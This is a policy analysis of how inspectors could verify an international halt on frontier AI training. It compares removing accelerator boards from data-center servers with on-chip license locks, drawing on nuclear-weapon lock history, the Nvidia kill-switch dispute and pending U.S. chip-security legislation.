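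Inspectors can also confirm that a part has been removed while learning little else. Bailey and Barish describe how inspectors under existing arms treaties counted the warheads on a missile by checking whether each position was occupied, while a cover hid the warheads' shape. Inspectors at a data center could similarly check for empty positions in a server with its power off, without seeing the AI models on its storage drives. To check a lock properly, however, they would need the full layout of the chip.

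But removal is not always this easy to check. Karas doubted that the other side could rule out a backup for a disabled missile part without detailed design information. Bailey and Barish thought it would be "virtually impossible" to verify that a missile was disabled in this way, even with constant and highly intrusive surveillance. Their objection applies only weakly to removed accelerator boards but much more strongly to removed network modules, because inspectors would need wiring plans for the servers and the building to be sure that the servers had no other fast connection.

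Karas suggested remote sensors on silo doors to detect anyone secretly putting parts back, which would work as long as nobody could reinstall the part without opening the door. For missiles kept in ordinary shelters, he worried that people with tools or small components might get in through the walls, floor or ceiling. A camera on the example site's loading dock would probably catch a truck carrying 125 boards, but it would miss a technician with optical modules in a pocket, so inspectors would have to search people too.

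### The store and the machines

Karas thought that inspectors who watched the missiles would gain little by also watching the removed warheads. Blair disagreed. He thought that monitoring the warheads would give each side more confidence, and he wanted both countries to disclose how many they had and where. Karas replied that such a system would be very hard to negotiate and that inspectors would have to follow each warhead from its missile to storage.

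Inspectors have to look in the machines because an operator may have spare accelerator boards, just as a country may have spare warheads. For accelerators, they also have to watch the store and follow the boards between it and the machines. A warhead can't be launched without a missile, and inspectors know where most of the missiles are. But an accelerator board needs only a server, electricity and cooling, which a government could set up in a building that inspectors have never seen. If inspectors watched only the example site, every rack there could stay empty while the stored boards trained a model in another city. Serial numbers would make the boards easier to follow, though an inspector should check the numbers on the chips and not just the labels on the crates.

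### How many servers to check

Inspectors can open a random sample of servers rather than all of them. If an operator has put boards back into 1% of the servers, each random check has a 99% chance of finding an empty one. The chance that *n* checks all miss the violation is about 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% at 299 checks. If the operator has put boards back into 10%, 29 checks are enough. These figures hold for any large population, whether a hundred thousand servers or a million.

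At a single site the number is slightly lower, because each check leaves fewer servers remaining. The table gives the figures for the example site's 12,500 servers.

| Servers secretly refilled | Accelerators running | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit | Servers to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 (10%) | 10,000 | 3 days | 29 |
| 125 (1%) | 1,000 | 29 days | 295 |
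| 13 (0.1%) | 104 | 9 months | about 2,570 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 years | about 9,700 |

Small violations are hard to find, but they also take a long time to matter. Inspectors could reasonably settle for catching a 1% violation in a halt of a few months, but they would need to catch violations as small as a dozen servers if the halt lasted several years.

The arithmetic assumes that the operator can't predict which servers the inspectors will open and can't move boards out of the way during the visit. Inspectors should pick the servers on the spot and let nothing leave the hall until they have finished.

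The same arithmetic applies to checking locks, but each check takes longer. The next table assumes that an inspector needs ten minutes to look inside a server, and an hour to remove a locked board and examine it for signs of tampering.

| Check at the example site | Cost |
|---|---|
| Look for missing boards in 299 servers | 50 hours of work |
| Look for missing boards in all 12,500 servers | 2,083 hours of work |
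| Examine 299 locked boards for tampering | 299 hours of work |
| Take apart and image 299 locked accelerators | $9.3 million worth of chips, plus the laboratory work |
| Collect attestations from all 100,000 accelerators | Very little, if the site has power and the keys are safe |

If parts are removed, twenty inspectors working eight hours a day could look inside every server in 13 days, so they wouldn't need to rely on sampling. Checking code locks by imaging the accelerators would require sampling, because imaging destroys them. A sample of 299 would use up chips worth roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency spent in a year on all its checks in Iran.

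### Restarts between visits

Opening a sample of servers shows only the state of the site on the day of the visit. If inspectors come every 90 days and the operator refills 125 servers the morning after they leave, those servers can reach the training limit three times before the next visit. Opening more servers per visit wouldn't help, because the servers were empty when the inspectors looked.

Surprise visits are better, though not by enough. If inspectors arrive on random days, about once a month, they have a 63% chance of turning up at least once during a 29-day training run. That chance falls to about 7% if 100 crews refill the site and reach the limit in 46 hours.

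Karas saw the same problem with missiles. If a country could gain an advantage by secretly reloading one or more missiles a day for a few weeks, its rival would need a great many inspections. If the concern was compliance from one year to the next, roughly the number of inspections that the START I treaty already allowed might be enough. He suggested door sensors because they would give prompt notice of large-scale work at the silos.

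Inspectors could monitor a data center with cameras on the doors, seals on the racks and meters on the power lines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes cameras and on-site counts as feasible immediately. Both suit removal well, because a restart would begin with crews visibly carrying boards in for days. Cameras would be of little use at a locked site, because only data has to arrive for a restart. Inspectors there would depend on the power meter. That is a good reason to cut the power to a locked site as well, since inspectors could then treat any return of power as a warning of a restart.

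How much warning inspectors need depends on how fast the site can restart. With stolen keys, an operator could reach the training limit in about eight hours, so even an instant alarm would give other governments no more than that to respond.

Inspectors may also lose their access when it matters most. Bailey and Barish expected that in a crisis the host would treat foreign inspectors as "enemy agents" and restrict them, which would probably make the crisis worse. Expelling the inspectors or unplugging their cameras would at least serve as a warning.

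### Does a lock save inspection or move it to the factory?

Supporters of locks see remote checking as one of the locks' main advantages. On-chip methods wouldn't require foreign inspectors to enter a data center, and might reveal less about what the owner does there.

Aarne and Petrie favor such hardware, but they think governments could do without a register of chips only if the chips were perfectly tamper-proof, the mechanism could always block a violation, and nobody was worried about chips that lack the mechanism. They consider it very unlikely that these conditions will all hold when governments first rely on the technology. Until they do, inspectors would still visit data centers to check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

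Aarne and Petrie propose putting cameras and representatives of each bloc inside the plants that make the security chips, and perhaps locking the machinery so that it can produce only the approved design. Randomly chosen laboratories not run by the manufacturer would test the chips. Customers would receive a random selection of chips, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.

Finally, inspectors would extensively test about one finished device in 1,000. If a factory had slipped in 1,000 altered chips, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Aarne and Petrie accept that inspectors might do the most expensive step, detailed imaging, on only some of the sample. If they imaged one sampled chip in ten, the chance of imaging an altered one would drop to about 10%. Aarne and Petrie think the other layers of oversight would make up the difference,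 since an attacker would have to beat all of them.

A lock moves much of the inspection to the factory. This can be worthwhile because a few plants make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a team stationed in one of them could vouch for millions of chips. But it works only for future chips, since nobody from a rival government watched the factory make existing ones such as the H100.

A lock also doesn't save much labor. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would fill about 2.5 million eight-chip servers. Looking inside each server once a year, at ten minutes apiece, would take about 420,000 hours, or the work of about 210 full-time inspectors, not counting travel. If inspectors are allowed into data centers, they can verify an empty server much more easily than a locked chip. But a lock could be checked remotely, though imperfectly, and that may be the only check available if a government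 will never let foreigners into its data centers.

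## Whether states and chip makers would accept each method

A government that keeps foreign inspectors out of its data centers may also refuse a lock if foreign parties hold some of the keys. Key holders who can withhold licenses during a halt can also withhold them to win a trade dispute. The licensing system might also fail and interrupt work that nobody meant to stop, such as a hospital's.

### Who wanted American PALs

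The United States offered permissive action link (PAL) technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, reasoning that locks on American weapons gave only half the protection if Soviet weapons had none. The Soviet Union developed a similar system.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited what American scientists could tell other countries about nuclear weapons, so they helped France indirectly. French scientists described their own work on PALs, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. When China asked for PAL technology in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, because explaining the locks would have revealed too much about American warheads.

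Many experts in the US government wanted to share permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan, whose arsenal they considered the most exposed to terrorists, but Washington decided that it legally could not. Pakistani officials also feared that the devices would contain a hidden kill switch for the United States to use. The New York Times revealed in 2007 that Washington had instead spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for Pakistan. American officials believe that Pakistan has since built its own version of a PAL.

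Pakistan would presumably have held the codes to its own weapons, yet it still suspected that the locks had a backdoor. A lock used to enforce an AI halt would openly give foreigners some control over the hardware, so a government as wary as Pakistan's would have more reason to reject it.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to a meeting over concerns about an American proposal to put tracking functions in advanced chips sold abroad (Taipei Times, 2025). According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the Cyberspace Administration of China accused the company of already building kill switches and tracking into its accelerators. The allegations focused on the H20, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

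Nvidia replied a week later, in English and Chinese, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied the accusation and urged American policymakers not to require such features. It argued that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, which hackers would try to find and use, and that a switch wired into a chip is a flaw the owner cannot remove. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

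Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain the keys and read what users had encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government dropped it after a public backlash.

Some of Nvidia's argument does not apply to an agreed halt. Nvidia objects to switches that work without the owner's knowledge and consent, but under an agreed halt the owner's government would have signed a treaty that publicly describes the lock. The keys to a license lock also can't decrypt anyone's data. But Nvidia is right that the lock creates a single point of failure, since one stolen signing key could unlock every chip that accepts it.

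Nvidia also has a commercial motive to object. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a worry that foreign customers who distrust American chips will turn to suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips were still well behind in 2025. Nvidia has restricted its customers' hardware before, with its 2021 cryptocurrency limiter, but that only slowed one kind of work and nobody could trigger it remotely.

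### What a trade dispute could do

The US government already bargains with access to chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that the Trump administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. On November 17, 2026, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

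An American export ban would stop new shipments to a Malaysian company, but the company would keep the accelerators it had already installed. If those accelerators needed new American licenses every week, the ban could also shut down a site the size of the example, with $3 billion worth of chips, within seven days. A buyer who expects such disputes would pay less for a locked chip or buy an unlocked one elsewhere.

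The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites an August filing in which Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China. Whatever its reasons, a government willing to limit its own access to these chips would probably not accept a US-controlled lock in order to buy more.

### How far current policy is from a lock

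Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the main chip-security bill in Congress, in May 2025 to stop smuggling, and it concerns where chips are. One way to comply would be a "ping", in which a trusted server sends a signal to a chip, the chip returns a signed proof of identity, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometers away. This method can't stop a smuggled chip from working.

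Under the Chip Security Act, a chip maker could add a lock voluntarily, but the government would need another law to demand one. The bill only prevents anyone from reading it as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill and quotes this clause, overstates it by describing the bill as forbidding kill switches.

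The bill also covers only chips outside the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. If Congress later required a lock on the same chips, it would restrict other countries' data centers but not American ones, and no rival would accept that as the basis for a joint halt.

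Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, has wanted to go further, and in 2025 he proposed rules that would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* presents Nvidia's post against kill switches as a response to a similar proposal by a lawmaker. In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring advanced chips to have a verified license before they could connect.

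Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him, though never in writing, that the tracking in the Chip Security Act was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) contrasts this with the public position of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia and had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

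Nvidia announced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Before the tool's release, TRT World described it as optional software that customers install to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, or about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or punish customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

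| Measure | What it involves | Could it keep a chip off? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Checks that exported chips have not gone to a forbidden destination | No | Before Congress |
| Fleet Intelligence | Software that reports a chip's identity and location | No | In use, and soon mandatory for some foreign customers |
| Foster's 2025 proposal | Location checks, and no start without a license | Yes | Not law |
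| Foster's planned bill | A license that the chip must verify before connecting | Possibly, depending on the text | Due in 2027 |

Nvidia made its announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced Congress over how advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg considered the announcement a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Political pressure can evidently change a chip maker's position somewhat, but Nvidia has not withdrawn its objection to kill switches.

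Several lawmakers want to attach the Chip Security Act and three other bills to the annual defense act, which Congress nearly always passes. The other three would give Congress more say over export decisions, press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment and regulate remote access to chips. None of them would disable an accelerator. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

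Congress was still considering the chip bills on December 3, when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group gives at least a couple of the measures as high as a 65% chance of passing. One reason for caution is that a bill to put American chip buyers first was dropped from the final text of last year's defense act. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which may help Foster's bill.

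### Shared keys, open designs and long licenses

Supporters of a lock could address the fear of a hostile key holder by sharing the keys. If the United States and China each appointed two of five key holders, a neutral country appointed the fifth, and a license needed three signatures, neither government could restart or block the hardware alone. For example, if the American holders refused to sign because of a tariff dispute, the two Chinese holders and the neutral one could still license China's accelerators.

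Governments have to choose between two risks. If a neutral holder decides every disagreement, both governments would put great pressure on that person. Requiring a signature from each side instead would make bribing the neutral holder useless, but it would let either side keep the other's hardware off indefinitely.

Chip makers could address suspicions of hidden switches by publishing the lock's design. A security block of 40,000 transistors probably contains few commercial secrets. But foreign auditors would need the layout of the entire chip to rule out a way around the lock, and Nvidia might refuse for much the same reason the Clinton administration refused China.

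A possible compromise, based on the arrangement with France, is for each country's chip makers to design their own locks and for engineers from the other country to comment on the designs. Huawei would not have to install an American circuit, but this would not reassure a reviewer who saw only what Huawei chose to describe.

Long licenses would protect owners from short disputes and technical failures. A data center with a one-year license, for example, could keep running through a dispute that lasted months. But the example site can reach the draft treaty's training limit in about seven hours. If a halt began the day after a one-year license was issued, the site could still complete more than 1,200 training runs of that size before the license expired.

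With security blocks, officials could still halt the site by cutting its electricity. But an ordinary power failure during a dispute would also erase the year's license, and the owner would have to ask the key holders for a new one. A backup power supply would reduce this risk but cost money. No license length suits both an owner who fears being cut off and an official who wants to stop the chips quickly.

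### What removal costs the owner

Physical removal gives foreigners no veto over the hardware as long as the parts stay in the country, but it has practical drawbacks for the owner.

The largest cost is idle capital. The example site's accelerators would lose $2.7 million in value a day, or about $2 billion over a two-year halt, while the owner kept paying for the building and any loans. A code lock would not reduce this cost, because a locked accelerator in a rack loses value as fast as one removed to a storeroom.

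Removal also adds handling costs. If two technicians need an hour to take out each of the 12,500 boards and another hour to put it back, the work takes 50,000 hours, or $5 million at an assumed $100 an hour. If 2% of the boards came back faulty, the damage would cost about $62 million. Nobody has published a damage rate for an operation like this, so the real cost of damage could be several times higher or lower.

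| Length of halt | Loss from idle accelerators | Added cost of removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $82 million | $67 million | 82% |
| 6 months | $500 million | $67 million | 13% |
| 2 years | $2 billion | $67 million | 3% |

On these assumptions, an owner would have good reason to resist removal for a one-month halt, but in a two-year halt cost would give the owner little reason to prefer a lock. The owner would still want to settle in advance who pays for broken boards and whether the chip maker will honor its warranty on equipment that government crews have handled. Governments could avoid some of these disputes by buying the accelerators, as the draft treaty allows, but taxpayers would then bear the loss.

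### Lawful work and unwelcome visitors

Removing a server's accelerators stops it from running AI for a hospital or research laboratory as well as from training a forbidden model. Crews could leave 125 servers intact to keep 1,000 accelerators working, but changing that number later would be slow. With code locks, key holders can license another 1,000 accelerators in minutes. Moving the 125 boards that hold that many accelerators would require two weeks' notice and an international body's approval under the draft treaty. Removing only the network modules would preserve more lawful work, but it is a weaker barrier to training.

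Owners would also have to let inspectors in to see the empty servers. Nvidia already checks customers' sites after delivery, and the Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits as an alternative to pings. That option matters to operators who keep their data centers off the internet. Trade associations that opposed the bill say many operators do this.

An inspector from a rival government would be harder to accept, particularly at a site that does military work or stores a company's most valuable models. Covers and escorts can hide the drives, but the inspector still learns the size and layout of the site. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for specifying only "periodic" audits, because an operator who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. Surprise visits would prevent this, but owners would find them the hardest to accept.

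Storing the boards abroad would raise the kill-switch objection again, because a government holding China's accelerators could refuse to return them during a trade dispute, just as a key holder could refuse to sign. A warehouse in Malaysia would presumably also need an exemption from the new American export limits on shipments there. Governments would much more readily accept storage at home under their own guards, as Pakistan accepted night-vision equipment and training, but they could then take the boards back whenever they chose.
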